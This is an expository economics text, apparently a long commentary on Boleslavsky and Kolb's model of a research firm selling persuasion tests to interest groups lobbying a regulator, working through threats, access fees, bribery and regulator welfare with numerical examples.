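This happens because the neutral test has improved. Under that test, the regulator delays at a belief of a. If it delays at a lower belief, the firm can recommend nuclear more often while posteriors still average to the prior. The neutral test now leads to each risky action 37.5 percent of the time instead of 30. R* is unchanged, so R* adds only 17.5 percentage points of solar and 7.5 of nuclear to the neutral test. A client at θ = 3/2 would pay 0.025 for that addition, down from 0.10, so the firm gives up little by not selling it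 to the keenest supporters of nuclear.

The firm also earns more per client, 0.453 instead of 0.436, when the regulator is harder to persuade to choose solar. L* sells for slightly more, at 0.625, although it now leads to solar 87.5 percent of the time instead of 93 percent. R* has also become more expensive, so buyers of L* gain less from switching to it, and the firm can charge them more.

If a moves in the other direction and reaches 4/15 (about 0.267), the cutoff passes 3/2 and nobody buys the neutral test.

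The gap between the thresholds also matters. Boleslavsky and Kolb note in their 2024 draft that as the two thresholds approach each other, the feasible set grows to fill the whole triangle. A regulator that delays only at beliefs between 0.45 and 0.55 will act on very little evidence, and at a prior of 1/2 the firm can make either action 91 percent likely. The firm then earns 0.670 per client, compared with 0.597 in the running example. Narrowing the gap further could raise this to at most 0.708.

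### Tests that cannot settle the matter

So far, L* and R* have each had a result that reveals the state with certainty. A real study of reactor costs may never make a regulator that sure. The model doesn't limit how sure a result can make the regulator, but the proof of the feasible set needs only a small change to allow for such a limit.

Suppose that no test can push the decision maker's belief below l or above h, where l is below a and h is above b. In the limit on L, the highest belief at which the decision maker takes R is now h instead of 1. In the limit on R, the lowest belief at which it takes L is now l instead of 0. The conditions become

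- (b − a)qL − (h − b)qR ≤ b − m
- (b − a)qR − (a − l)qL ≤ m − a,

together with qL + qR ≤ 1. The construction that turns any such bundle into a test works as before, with l and h at the ends of the scale. It needs the intermediary to be able to produce every spread of posteriors between l and h that averages to the prior. It can do so if its best study has two results, which leave beliefs of l and h, because it can blur that study to reach anything in between. If the best study has more results than that, the feasible set may be smaller.

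R* now leaves the decision maker with belief l or b, so it leads to R with probability (m − l)/(b − l). L* leads to L with probability (h − m)/(h − a). The case is balanced when b + l < 2m < a + h. With l = 0.1 and h = 1, the balanced priors in the running example run from 0.383 to 0.625, instead of from 1/3 to 0.625.

At a prior of 3/10, if the firm can't prove that reactors will run over budget, its unfavourable result lowers the regulator's belief only to 0.1, so the firm has to give that result more often to keep the average belief at 3/10. R* then leads to nuclear 35 percent of the time instead of 45. The slope of the limit on R falls from 0.6 to 0.36, so each extra point of nuclear comes with 2.8 extra points of solar instead of 1.7. The cutoff for the neutral test falls from 1.25 to about 0.78, and nearly half of all clients buy it.

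| Prior 3/10 | l = 0 | l = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R* | (0.55, 0.45) at 0.425 | (0.647, 0.353) at 0.417 |
| Neutral test | (0.3, 0.3) at 0.30 | (0.188, 0.188) at 0.188 |
| L* | (0.933, 0.067) at 0.617 | (0.933, 0.067) at 0.560 |
| Share buying the neutral test | 17% | 48% |
| Revenue per client | 0.436 | 0.331 |

The neutral test has more buyers even though it is much weaker than before. At a prior of 1/2, the same limit reduces the firm's revenue by only about 2 percent, because the neutral test can still give even odds without certainty.

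If the limit comes from one particular research method, l and h also change with the prior. Suppose the most informative research the firm can do is the earlier study, with results "promising" and "unpromising". At a prior of 1/2, l is 0.125 and h is 0.75, so the firm can sell both solar and nuclear. At a prior of 3/10, h is only 0.56, and no blurred version of the study can get the regulator to back nuclear. The firm can then sell only a higher chance of solar, up to 84 percent. It does best to charge 0.42 to the third of clients with θ below 1/2 and sell nothing to the groups that want nuclear, which earns it an average of 0.14 across all clients.

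The literature on persuasion by a single interested party has several versions of this limit. In *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023), an online platform sees only an imperfect prediction of the facts, so it can use only some of the schemes it could use if it saw the facts themselves. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) provides general tools for finding the best test under limits on how informative it may be, when only the average of the decision maker's belief matters.

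Noise can also garble a test result on its way to the decision maker. *Noisy persuasion* studies the prosecutor and the judge when messages between them sometimes arrive garbled. The prosecutor then gains from having more than two messages, although two are enough without noise. More noise can even help the prosecutor, because it may change the pattern of errors in the prosecutor's favour. A research firm whose reports reach the regulator through a careless press might therefore want more than three results, and the rule that it needs only one result per action would no longer hold.

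### Tests that cost money

Persuading through a noisy channel is closely related to persuading with a costly test. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) studies a sender who faces a series of persuasion problems and must communicate through a noisy channel. The sender's best average payoff is the same as if it paid a fee proportional to the information it conveyed.

*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) works out how such a fee affects the prosecutor. It assumes that an investigation costs more the more it reduces uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is greatest when guilt and innocence are equally likely and zero when either is certain. At a moderate cost, the prosecutor stops short of proving innocence. The judge's belief in guilt is 0.15 when she acquits and still 0.5 when she convicts, and convictions fall from 60 percent to 43.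 At a high cost, the prosecutor doesn't investigate.

Boleslavsky and Kolb sketch the method for the intermediary but don't solve an example. The intermediary would find the cheapest test for each feasible bundle and subtract its cost from revenue. Bundles of equal profit would no longer lie on straight lines, so the best bundle for some clients could lie partway along a side instead of at a corner.

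A small example supports their guess that small costs would change little. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and a test costs 0.1 times the variance of the beliefs it produces, another measure that Gentzkow and Kamenica's approach allows. L* then costs 0.0125, R* costs 0.0083, and the cheapest neutral test costs 0.0063. The intermediary sells L* to clients below θ = 0.236, the neutral test to those from 0.244 to 0.994, and R* to those above 1.011. The clients in the gaps, fewer than 2 percent of the total, buy intermediate tests, such as one that leads to solar 40 percent of the time and to nuclear 60 percent.

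A tiny cost is enough to make the intermediary choose the least revealing of the many tests with even odds. That test leaves the regulator's belief at 1/4 or 3/4.

The same method works when the intermediary cares about the decision. A research firm might also work for reactor builders, so that a decision for nuclear is worth an extra 0.2 to it. When it compares bundles, it adds 0.2 for each unit of qR. At a prior of 1/2, the cutoff for L* falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and the cutoff for R* from 1 to 0.95. The firm raises the price of L* from 0.583 to 0.60 and cuts the price of R* from 0.75 to 0.725, giving up a little revenue to steer clients towards nuclear. If it cared whether the regulator got the decision right, it would no longer be indifferent among tests that give the same bundle.

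### Different populations of clients

When types are evenly spread, the cutoff for L* in the balanced case lies halfway between 1/2 and the lowest type, and the cutoff for R* lies halfway between 1/2 and the highest. So the intermediary always sells the tilted test to the more committed half of the clients on each side. In the unbalanced case, the cutoff between R* and the neutral test lies halfway between 5/2 and the lowest type, so the highest type doesn't affect it.

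| Types spread evenly from | L* below | R* above (prior 1/2) | Neutral test above (prior 3/10) | Revenue, prior 1/2 | Revenue, prior 3/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | nobody | 0.552 | 0.498 |
| 0 to 3/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 0.597 | 0.436 |
| −1/2 to 3/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.604 | 0.508 |
| −2 to 3/2 | −3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.685 | 0.787 |

When types run from −1/2 to 3/2 and the prior is 1/2, every moderate buys the neutral test, and only extremists, the clients who would pay to prevent one of the risky actions, buy L* or R*. Compared with the running example, the intermediary has new clients who want solar very badly. To charge them more for L*, it stops selling that test to types between 0 and 1/4 and raises the price from 0.583 to 0.667.

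In the last row, the new clients matter so much that at a prior of 3/10 everyone above θ = 1/4 gets the neutral test, including some who prefer solar. No right-leaning client buys R*, so none gains when the prior shifts towards solar. Boleslavsky and Kolb's result that some right-leaning clients gain requires the cutoff for the neutral test to be above 1/2. They show that the cutoff is above 1/2 if clients are concentrated symmetrically around the neutral type, for instance with a single-peaked distribution between 0 and 1.

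When test quality is lower, more of the most extreme clients also buy the tests that rule out the action they hate. With types from 0 to 3 and a prior of 1/2, setting l = 0.1 lowers the cutoff for the test that rules out solar from 2.75 to 2.28, which raises its share of buyers from 8 to 24 percent. Lower quality makes R* worse but does not affect this test, which needs only beliefs of 1/4 and 2/3.

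### Where the default lies

The clients' payoffs are based on a line of policies with delay at 1/2, midway between solar and nuclear. If small solar schemes will continue whatever the regulator does, delay is closer to solar, so we move it to s = 1/4 and keep everything else the same.

Because a client's loss grows with the square of its distance from the policy, two clients can value a test differently only if the test changes the average position of policy. A test is therefore neutral, meaning that all clients value it equally, if it leaves that average where delay would have put it. With delay at 1/4, a neutral test must make solar three times as likely as nuclear, rather than equally likely. Boleslavsky and Kolb say that the analysis otherwise carries over, with a line of a different slope in place of the diagonal.

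The change can balance an unbalanced case even if beliefs stay the same. At a prior of 3/10, the intermediary can now produce a neutral test that never leads to delay. This test has odds of 75 to 25 and lies between L* and R*. The intermediary sells L* at 0.654 to clients below 1/4, the neutral test at 0.5625 to those between 1/4 and 1, and R* at 0.7625 to the rest. The case with a prior of 1/2 used to be balanced, but now even L* leads to nuclear a third of the time. Because this is more than a quarter, every test that always leads to a risky action appeals more to clients further to the right, so the case is unbalanced in favour of nuclear.

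Clients may also like delay for its own sake. In the 2024 draft, Boleslavsky and Kolb subtract a constant c from the value of both risky actions, which is the same as making delay worth c. With c = 0.2 and a prior of 1/2, the same clients buy the same tests and every price falls by 0.2. At a prior of 3/10, the price of the neutral test falls by only 0.12, because it leads to delay 40 percent of the time. The neutral test becomes relatively more attractive, and the cutoff above which clients buy it falls from 1.25 to 0.85.

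When c is above 1/2, clients near the middle would rather have delay than even odds of solar and nuclear, and the intermediary sells them nothing. In the running example, the intermediary then earns more at a balanced prior by replacing L* and R*, contrary to the draft's expectation that both would stay on the menu with fewer buyers. At a prior of 1/2 with c = 0.6, the best menu of L* and R* earns 0.056 per client, while a menu of two other tests earns 0.092. One of these tests leads to solar 40 percent of the time, never leads to nuclear, and sells for 0.08. The other leads to nuclear 60 percent of the time, never leads to solar, and sells for 0.27. Clients below θ = 0.2 buy the solar test and clients above 1.05 buy the nuclear one. Once clients value delay, a test that sometimes ends in delay harms them less, and they will pay more to be sure of avoiding the action they like least.

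## Threats, access fees and bribes

The research firm's menu depends on how much power the firm has. Here the firm designs every study, but if a group buys nothing, the regulator hears nothing. Boleslavsky and Kolb also consider a stronger firm, which can publish a study that nobody ordered, and a weaker one, which controls only whether the regulator sees a study that the client designs. An earlier version of their paper includes a third case, in which the decision itself is for sale.

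### A study nobody ordered

Suppose the firm announces that it will run a study of its own choosing and show it to the regulator if a group refuses to buy. This study is a coercive test. Unlike a shopper who turns down a television, a group that turns down a study still has to live with whatever the regulator decides.

A threat that leads to the bundle (qL, qR) is worth (1 − θ)qL + θqR to a client who refuses. For moderates, with θ between 0 and 1, this is never negative, so the threat can't hurt them. If all clients are moderates, the firm can't do better by using threats. This result depends on delay being the default. As Boleslavsky and Kolb note, if the regulator were already going to back nuclear, the firm could threaten even moderates with a study that made nuclear less likely.

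In the running example, a third of clients have θ above 1 and prefer delay to solar, so the firm can threaten them with a study that sometimes leads to solar and never to nuclear. If the study leads to solar 20 percent of the time, a client at θ = 3/2 loses 0.10 by refusing to buy. But a client at θ = 0 gains 0.20 by refusing, so it will pay 0.20 less for anything on the menu. The firm can't avoid this by making a separate threat for each kind of client, because a client who refuses would pick the threat it liked best.

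### Building the best threat

At a prior of 3/10, the menu without threats prices L* at 0.617, R* at 0.425 and the neutral test at 0.30. Buyers of R* keep 0.125 − 0.1θ after paying. Boleslavsky and Kolb build a threat from this menu in two steps.

First, the firm chooses a threat worth exactly 0.125 − 0.1θ to a client who refuses, such as the bundle (0.125, 0.025). Buyers of R* are then just willing to keep buying it. Clients above θ = 5/4, who used to buy the neutral test, would lose by refusing, so they are now willing to pay 0.425 for R* too. The firm earns 0.125 more from each of them, and they make up a sixth of all clients.

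Next, the firm cuts both probabilities in the threat by 0.025, to (0.1, 0). Refusing is then worth 0.025 less to clients of every type, so the firm can raise every price by 0.025. R* costs 0.45 and L* costs 0.642, and nobody buys the neutral test. Revenue rises from 0.436 to 0.482 per client.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1/4 | θ = 1 | θ = 5/4 | θ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept without the threat | 0.317 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
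| Worth of refusing under the threat | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.05 |
| Kept under the threat | 0.292 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.05 |

Every client buys, so the firm never runs the coercive test. Every client is worse off than before, and those above θ = 1 are worse off than if the firm did not exist. The client at θ = 3/2 pays 0.45 for a test that is worth 0.40 to it, because refusing would leave it 0.05 worse off than if there were no firm. Clients lose about 0.027 on average, and the firm gains this amount. The firm gains about 0.019 more by selling the strongest supporters of nuclear power the test they like best instead of the neutral one.

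The threat works because it has the same tilt as R*. Its general form is

C* = (1 − 2m/b, 0),

where 1 − 2m/b is the amount by which R* makes solar likelier than nuclear. Subtract the worth of refusing from the worth of R*, and the result is 0.45 for everyone. Under the threat, R* therefore does the job that the neutral test did without it. The firm can charge its full value, and no one gains by pretending to be someone who wants it less.

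The firm earns less with either a milder or a harsher threat. With the milder threat (0.05, 0), it earns 0.459. With the harsher threat (0.2, 0), a client at θ = 1/4 would gain 0.15 by refusing, so the firm would have to cut the price of R* to 0.375 to keep that client. It earns more by selling the middle clients a compromise that leads to solar 60 percent of the time and nuclear 40 percent, but even then it earns only 0.444.

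The threat is worth more when the prior is lower. At a prior of 0.275, C* is (0.175, 0) and raises revenue from 0.364 to 0.444. At a prior of 1/3, where the case becomes balanced, C* is (0, 0).

### When a threat pays

Proposition 5 in Boleslavsky and Kolb's paper covers the unbalanced case. If the cutoff above which clients buy the neutral test is greater than 1, the best menu must include a threat. (If nobody buys that test, the highest type replaces the cutoff.) The proposition also uses θ**, the cutoff above which clients buy R* in the balanced case. If the first cutoff is above 1 and θ** is at most 1, C* is the best threat, and the firm sells L* to clients below θ* and R* to everyone else. In the running example the first cutoff is 5/4 and θ** is exactly 1, the highest value allowed. Boleslavsky and Kolb add that, when both conditions hold, each client's test is at least as informative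 for the decision maker as it would be without the threat.

Suppose instead that the firm sees the type of any client that buys but not of one that refuses, so it must still use the same threat for everyone. It charges each client the value of the client's favourite test minus the worth of refusing, so it wants the threat that is worth least to clients on average. A threat's worth is linear in θ, so its average worth equals its worth to a client of average type. In the running example the average type is 0.75, a moderate, so this firm makes no threat.

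If types ran from 0 to 3, the average would be 1.5, and the same firm would use the harshest threat available, which leads to solar 88 percent of the time and never to nuclear. It would earn 0.44 more per client. A client at θ = 3 would pay 2.12 for a test worth 0.36 to it, while a client at θ = 0 would pay 0.053 for L*. If the firm could also see the types of clients who refuse, it would threaten only those with types above 1. In the running example, this would raise its revenue from 0.539 to 0.612.

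In the running example, the firm makes a threat only when it can't see its clients' types. Jullien's method explains this by giving each client's participation constraint a weight. A threat raises revenue by making refusal less attractive to the clients whose constraints hold prices down, so its value depends on the average type under these weights. When the firm sees types, it charges every client the most it will pay, and the weights equal the population shares. When it doesn't, and the prior is 3/10, nearly all the weight falls on the highest types, who keep no surplus. The weighted average type is then 1.46, a type that dislikes solar.

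Once the firm uses C*, every client above 1/4 is indifferent between buying and refusing, and the weight can spread evenly from θ = 1/2 to θ = 3/2, which lowers the average θ to 1. Solar is worth nothing to a client at θ = 1, so that client values every threat at zero or more, and C* at exactly zero. With these weights, R* is also the best test to sell to everyone above 1/4, so no other combination of menu and threat can earn more.

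The same check gives the answer for the balanced example, which Proposition 5 does not cover. At a prior of 1/2, the weight lies evenly between 1/4 and 1, so the average type is 0.625. The firm does best without a threat, even though a third of its clients would hate to see solar chosen.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If types run from 0 to 2, the balanced case's cutoff is 5/4 and the second condition fails, yet C* is still the best threat. If types run from −2 to 3/2, the first condition fails because the firm sells the neutral test to everyone above 1/4, but the weighted average is still 1.05, so a small threat raises the firm's profit. If types run from −3 to 3/2, the average drops to 0.82 and the firm makes no threat, because so many clients badly want solar that even a small free chance of it would cost the firm more than it could gain from the others.

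### Threats in auctions

Economists had studied threats of this kind in auctions. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, start with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that somebody else would buy them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and both countries paid. In 1994 Ukraine received 350 million dollars in American economic aid and another 350 million for dismantling weapons, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about 900 million dollars of Ukraine's debts.

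In their model, a buyer who doesn't get the object may suffer, depending on who does. Suppose each of two buyers values an object at 10 and would lose 30 if the other got it. The seller tells each buyer that the object will go to its rival if it refuses to take part. If the seller sells to one of them, that buyer will pay 40, its own value plus the loss it avoids. The other buyer suffers whether or not it takes part, so it pays nothing. If the seller keeps the object, each buyer will pay 30 to avoid the loss, and the seller collects 60.

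This threat needs a second buyer. With only one, the seller has no rival to hand the object to, and Jehiel and colleagues rule out forcing it on a buyer who has refused. Boleslavsky and Kolb's intermediary can threaten a single client because the harm comes from the decision maker, whose choice affects the client whether or not the client buys.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, find that some buyers in such markets can do best by staying out, even though this doesn't protect them from the harm. But Lu, in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, finds that every buyer takes part in the auction that raises the most revenue, and that the seller may threaten to destroy the object if a buyer stays out.

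### Would the firm carry it out?

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to whatever it announces. Boleslavsky and Kolb assume the same of their intermediary, and they do not ask what it would want to do after a client refused.

By then, running C* won't recover the lost fee. If tests cost nothing, the firm is indifferent and may as well carry out its threat. If they cost anything, a firm that thinks only of this client would rather not run C*. But C* should be cheap because it is a very weak study. It lowers the regulator's belief from 0.30 to 0.25 one time in ten, and raises it to about 0.31 the rest of the time. A firm that deals with many groups may well pay that much so that the next one takes its threats seriously.

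A threat can work even if clients aren't sure the firm will carry it out. If they think there is an even chance, a threat of (0.2, 0) affects them exactly as C* would if they were sure of it. The harshest threat of this kind is (0.88, 0), so the firm can get the full benefit as long as clients think there is at least an 11 percent chance that it will follow through. This assumes that a harsher threat is as believable as a mild one, which is doubtful.

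The more serious difficulty is that the firm will be tempted to make a second, lower offer after a refusal. A group at θ = 1 that has refused to pay 0.45 for R* would still pay 0.40, and the firm would rather have 0.40 than nothing. If groups expect a second offer, they will turn down the first. The firm therefore has to commit to ending the negotiation after a refusal, which is harder than committing to a cheap study.

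The threat also requires that the firm can produce evidence without the client's consent. A laboratory that needs samples from its client can't do this, but a think tank working from public records can. Boleslavsky and Kolb suggest that their model also describes a manager who writes references for an intern in exchange for effort. The intern can't easily block the reference, because a future employer is likely to ask for one even if the intern has refused to work harder, and the manager has to write something.

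### Paying only for access

An online platform decides who can show political adverts to its audience, and at what price, but it usually doesn't write the adverts. In Boleslavsky and Kolb's model of this, the client designs its own test and can pay a fee p to have the decision maker see it. The client pays before the result is known. If it doesn't pay, the decision maker learns nothing.

Each paying client runs the test it prefers, L* or R*, and will pay up to what that test is worth to it. The intermediary chooses a single fee, as a seller with one product would.

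In Boleslavsky and Kolb's running example, the best such fee shuts no one out, although they write that it excludes the highest types in the unbalanced case and the middle ones in the balanced case. At a prior of 1/2, the client willing to pay least is the one at θ = 1/2, who would pay 0.50. A fee of 0.50 therefore earns 0.50 per client, while a fee of 0.55 would drive away the sixth of clients with θ between 0.35 and 0.60 and earn only 0.458. At a prior of 3/10, the client willing to pay least is the one at θ = 3/2, who would pay 0.40, and 0.40 is the best fee. A fee of 0.42 would lose 13 percent of clients and earn 0.364.

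The question is how many clients are near the bottom. Let p₀ be the lowest amount that any client would pay, and g the density of clients at that amount. If the intermediary raises the fee from p₀ by a small amount ε, it gains ε from nearly everybody and loses p₀ from each of the gε clients who leave. Shutting some clients out therefore pays if

p₀ · g < 1.

If p₀ · g is above 1, a small increase in the fee reduces revenue. A large increase could still raise revenue if the clients fall into separate groups, some willing to pay far more than others.

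The density g depends on how types are distributed and on the tilt of the client's favourite test, which is how quickly willingness to pay changes with type. In the unbalanced case, g is the density of types at the top divided by the size of the tilt of R*. In the running example, g is 0.667 / 0.1 = 6.7, so p₀ · g is 2.7. R* has so little tilt at this prior that right-leaning clients would all pay nearly the same amount, and any rise in the fee loses many of them. In the balanced case, clients leave on both sides of θ = 1/2, at rates that depend on the tilt of L* for left-leaning clients and the tilt of R* for right-leaning ones. Here g is 0.667 × (1/0.333 + 1/0.5) = 3.3, and p₀ · g is 1.7.

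Other examples meet the condition. At priors below about 0.267, R* has more tilt and the client at the top would pay much less. At a prior of 0.26, the best fee is 0.305, which shuts out the top 8 percent of clients but raises earnings per client only from 0.280 to 0.282. In the balanced case, the intermediary shuts clients out if types are spread widely enough. With types from −2 to 3/2 and a prior of 1/2, it charges 0.60, loses the one-seventh of clients closest to neutral, and earns 0.514.

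The effect of a higher fee also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the unbalanced case, a bell-shaped distribution that thins out towards the top has very few clients who would pay p₀, so a higher fee loses almost nobody and Boleslavsky and Kolb's claim holds. In the balanced case, the same bell centred on θ = 1/2 puts most clients at the bottom of the price range, and the intermediary would rather keep them. Keeping clients also affects how much the decision maker learns, since it hears nothing from those who stay away.

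An intermediary that sells only access earns less than one that designs the tests, even when nobody stays away. At a prior of 1/2 it earns 0.50 rather than 0.597, and at a prior of 3/10 it earns 0.40 rather than 0.436. If it could set separate prices for L* and R*, it would earn 0.522 at 1/2 and 0.432 at 3/10. So most of the loss at 1/2 comes from being unable to offer a neutral test, while most of the loss at 3/10 comes from having to charge one price, which prevents it from making L* expensive and letting mild supporters of solar settle for R*. When it sells only access, clients all get the test they like best, and on average they keep four times as much as under the best menu at 1/2 and twice as much at 3/10.

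The fee would work differently if clients could look at the result before paying. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2023) studies an intermediary that tests an asset for its owner, who can then show the score to possible buyers. The market can't tell an owner who hides a bad score from one who never had the asset tested. The intermediary always charges for disclosing the score but doesn't always charge for running the test. Boleslavsky and Kolb avoid this complication by making the client pay before seeing the result. The owner in Ali and colleagues' model also has no private information when dealing with the intermediary, so the intermediary doesn't have to sort its customers by type.

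### Selling the decision itself

The August 2024 version of the paper also compares persuasion with bribery, and its abstract refers to "overt bribery". The February 2025 version omits both the comparison and the mention in the abstract. The calculation behind the comparison is short and does not depend on anything that later changed.

If the regulator cares only about money, or the intermediary can dictate its decision, the seller of a decision doesn't need to influence what the regulator believes. The 2024 version gives the example of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, whom a jury convicted in 2011 on charges that included conspiring to solicit bribes over the appointment of a senator. The seller can offer any bundle in the triangle, including a certainty of solar or of nuclear. The limits on L and R no longer apply, so balanced and unbalanced cases no longer differ.

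The best menu has the same cutoffs as the balanced menu of tests. In the running example, clients below θ = 1/4 pay 0.75 for solar, clients above θ = 1 pay 1 for nuclear, and those in between pay 0.50 for a coin toss between the two. The seller earns 0.708 per client at any prior. It does not benefit from a threat here, because the weighted average type is again 0.625.

| Revenue per client | Prior 1/2 | Prior 3/10 |
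|---|---|---|
| Access fee | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Menu of tests | 0.597 | 0.436 |
| Menu of tests with the best threat | 0.597 | 0.482 |
| Menu of tests, types visible, no threat | 0.694 | 0.539 |
| Menu of decisions | 0.708 | 0.708 |

Having to persuade the regulator costs the intermediary 0.111 per client at a prior of 1/2 and 0.272 at a prior of 3/10, where evidence can rarely get the regulator to back nuclear. The difference matters most to the strongest supporters of nuclear. A bribe always gets them nuclear, while the menu of tests without threats gets it for them 30 percent of the time at a prior of 3/10.

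The comparison favors bribery because it assumes the regulator doesn't mind making a bad decision. Suppose it does mind, and its payoffs are in the same money as the clients'. At a prior of 1/2, choosing solar without evidence costs the regulator 0.25 on average and choosing nuclear costs it 0.167, so somebody has to compensate it for the loss. The best menu of decisions then earns 0.508 after compensation, less than the 0.597 from selling tests. A regulator that follows a test's recommendation needs no compensation, because the recommended action is the best one for it given what it has learned. At a prior of 3/10, bribery still earns more than the menu of tests, 0.482 against 0.436, but only because the regulator is already close to choosing solar and needs just 0.05 in compensation to do so.

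## Whether the decision maker ends up better informed

The research firm and its clients care about which option the regulator picks. The regulator wants to pick the right one, and it pays nothing for the research. In the running example, if the regulator learns nothing, it delays and gets 0 at either prior, so the value of a test to the regulator is its average payoff after the test.

At a prior of 1/2, L* has two possible results. One recommends solar and leaves the regulator's belief at exactly 1/4, where solar is worth no more to it than delay, so the regulator gains nothing. The other, which occurs a third of the time, proves that reactors will come in near budget. Backing nuclear is then worth 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so L* is worth 0.111. The regulator gains from L* only when the result disappoints a client who wanted solar. R* works the same way in reverse. A quarter of the time it proves that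 reactors will run over budget, which makes solar worth 1/4, so R* is worth 0.0625. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, by contrast, gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, because the result that disappointed the prosecutor led her only to acquit, which she would have done anyway.

| Worth to the regulator | Prior 1/2 | Prior 3/10 |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| R* | 0.0625 | 0.138 |
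| Neutral test, least informative version | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| Neutral test, most informative version | 0.292 | 0.075 |
| Full disclosure of the state | 0.292 | 0.275 |

### The case for a monopolist

Boleslavsky and Kolb compare the firm's menu with what they call unmediated communication, in which each client runs its own favourite test in front of the regulator. At a prior of 1/2, the third of clients who lean left would run L* and the rest would run R*, and the regulator would get 0.079 on average.

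With the menu, the regulator can get 0.185. The firm can't see its clients' types, so to protect its prices it sells a neutral test to the clients in the middle, half of the total. The regulator loses the L* or R* that those clients would have run, but the neutral test can be much more revealing, because a client's favourite test blurs the facts as far as the client's aims allow, while a neutral test only has to make solar and nuclear equally likely.

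Boleslavsky and Kolb derive the most revealing neutral test for the balanced case in their Lemma 3. Since the two recommendations are equally likely, the two posteriors must be equally far from the prior, one on each side. The firm can push them apart until one reaches 0 or 1. The posteriors are then 0 and 0.8 at a prior of 0.4, and 0.2 and 1 at a prior of 0.6. At a prior of 1/2, they are 0 and 1, so the test fully reveals the state.

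Full disclosure is worth strictly more to the regulator than L* or R*. The value of each test changes smoothly with the prior, so the neutral test also beats both at priors close enough to 1/2. This gives Proposition 4, which states that for any regulator whose lower threshold is below 1/2 and upper threshold is above it, there is a range of priors around 1/2 in which the regulator does better with the monopolist than with unmediated communication. The result holds for any distribution of clients, because each client that the firm moves to the neutral test gives the regulator better information than it would otherwise have had.

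The proposition doesn't specify how wide the range is. In the running example it covers every balanced prior, from 1/3 to 5/8. At a prior of 0.4, the best neutral test is worth 0.192 to the regulator, against 0.067 for L* and 0.10 for R*. The range is narrower when the regulator is hard to persuade in both directions. Suppose it backs solar only at beliefs up to 0.05 and nuclear only from 0.9, and its prior is 0.46. L* is then worth 0.043 to it, the best neutral test 0.035 and R* 0.024. The regulator then gains when the firm moves a supporter of nuclear to the neutral test and loses when it moves a supporter of solar, so the net effect depends on who the clients are. Boleslavsky and Kolb acknowledge this in a footnote.

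### Which neutral test the firm would run

The weak point in the argument is its assumption about which neutral test the firm runs. At a prior of 1/2, full disclosure is only one of many neutral tests, and neither the firm nor its clients care which one the firm runs. Boleslavsky and Kolb assume that it runs the one the regulator likes best, reasoning that this helps the regulator and hurts nobody.

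If x is the lower of the two posteriors, the neutral test is worth 0.292 − x to the regulator. With posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, it is worth only 0.042, less than either L* or R*. The regulator's average payoff under the menu then falls from 0.185 to 0.060, below the 0.079 it would get if clients ran their own tests. This reverses the conclusion, even though the menu, the prices and the firm's revenue are unchanged.

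The reversal doesn't depend much on the regulator's exact payoffs. In the running example, it disappears only if the regulator's stakes in the nuclear decision are more than nine times its stakes in the solar one.

Even a tiny cost of testing pushes towards the bad outcome, because it makes the firm choose the least revealing neutral test. In the earlier example, where a test costs 0.1 times the variance of the beliefs it produces, this choice saves the firm 0.019 on every middling client. Boleslavsky and Kolb expect small costs to leave the menu much the same. That is right for the bundles and prices, but the regulator can lose most of the menu's benefit as soon as information costs anything.

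Uncertainty about the regulator's exact thresholds would push the opposite way. If the firm thinks the lower threshold could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, a test that leaves the belief at 1/4 leads the regulator to choose solar only half the times the test recommends it. Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 would be safe, and the extra precision would cost the firm less than 0.003 per client at the same rate. A neutral test with those posteriors is worth 0.092 to the regulator, which is enough to keep the menu ahead. The break-even posteriors are about 0.21 and 0.79, so the paper's conclusion survives if the firm leaves itself a margin of error of about four percentage points, which seems a modest requirement. But with a margin that small, the regulator gets only 0.085 on average, hardly better than the 0.079 it would get without the firm.

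The regulator could also cover the extra 0.019 itself, since moving from the least to the most informative neutral test is worth 0.25 to it. It could go further and refuse to read any study that doesn't reveal everything the firm could have found out. At a prior of 1/2, full disclosure is itself a neutral test, so the firm would sell it to every client at 0.50 and the regulator would get 0.292. At a prior of 3/10, the firm would charge 0.35 and the 42 percent of clients who most want nuclear would not buy, but the regulator would still average 0.160, more than under any menu considered so far at that prior. This rule is hard to keep, though, because a regulator that already has an L* study does better to read it than to throw it away. The regulator also may not be able to tell a deliberately blurred study from one that was simply difficult to do.

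Reputation might help a firm that advises the same regulator many times. In the model, the regulator reads every study with equal care. A real regulator has limited time, and may pay more attention to a firm whose past studies left the regulator sure of its decision than to one whose studies always left it undecided.

### When the prior is low

In an unbalanced case, only one test produces each bundle on the menu, so the firm has no choice of test and the effect on the regulator is fully determined. Proposition 4 doesn't cover this effect, which helps the regulator in some unbalanced cases and hurts it in others.

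At a prior of 3/10 in the running example, the menu gives the regulator 0.108, against 0.099 if clients run their own tests. The difference comes from two groups of clients, each a sixth of the total. Mild supporters of solar buy R* from the menu but would run L* themselves, and R* is worth 0.115 more to the regulator per client. The keenest supporters of nuclear buy the neutral test B but would run R* themselves, and B is worth 0.0625 less.

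The second group grows if there are more extreme clients. If types run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 3/2, three eighths of clients buy B and only an eighth move from L* to R*. The regulator then does worse under the menu, getting 0.100 instead of 0.109 without it.

| Regulator's average payoff | Clients run their own tests | Menu | Menu with the best threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/2, most informative neutral test | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
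| Prior 1/2, least informative neutral test | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
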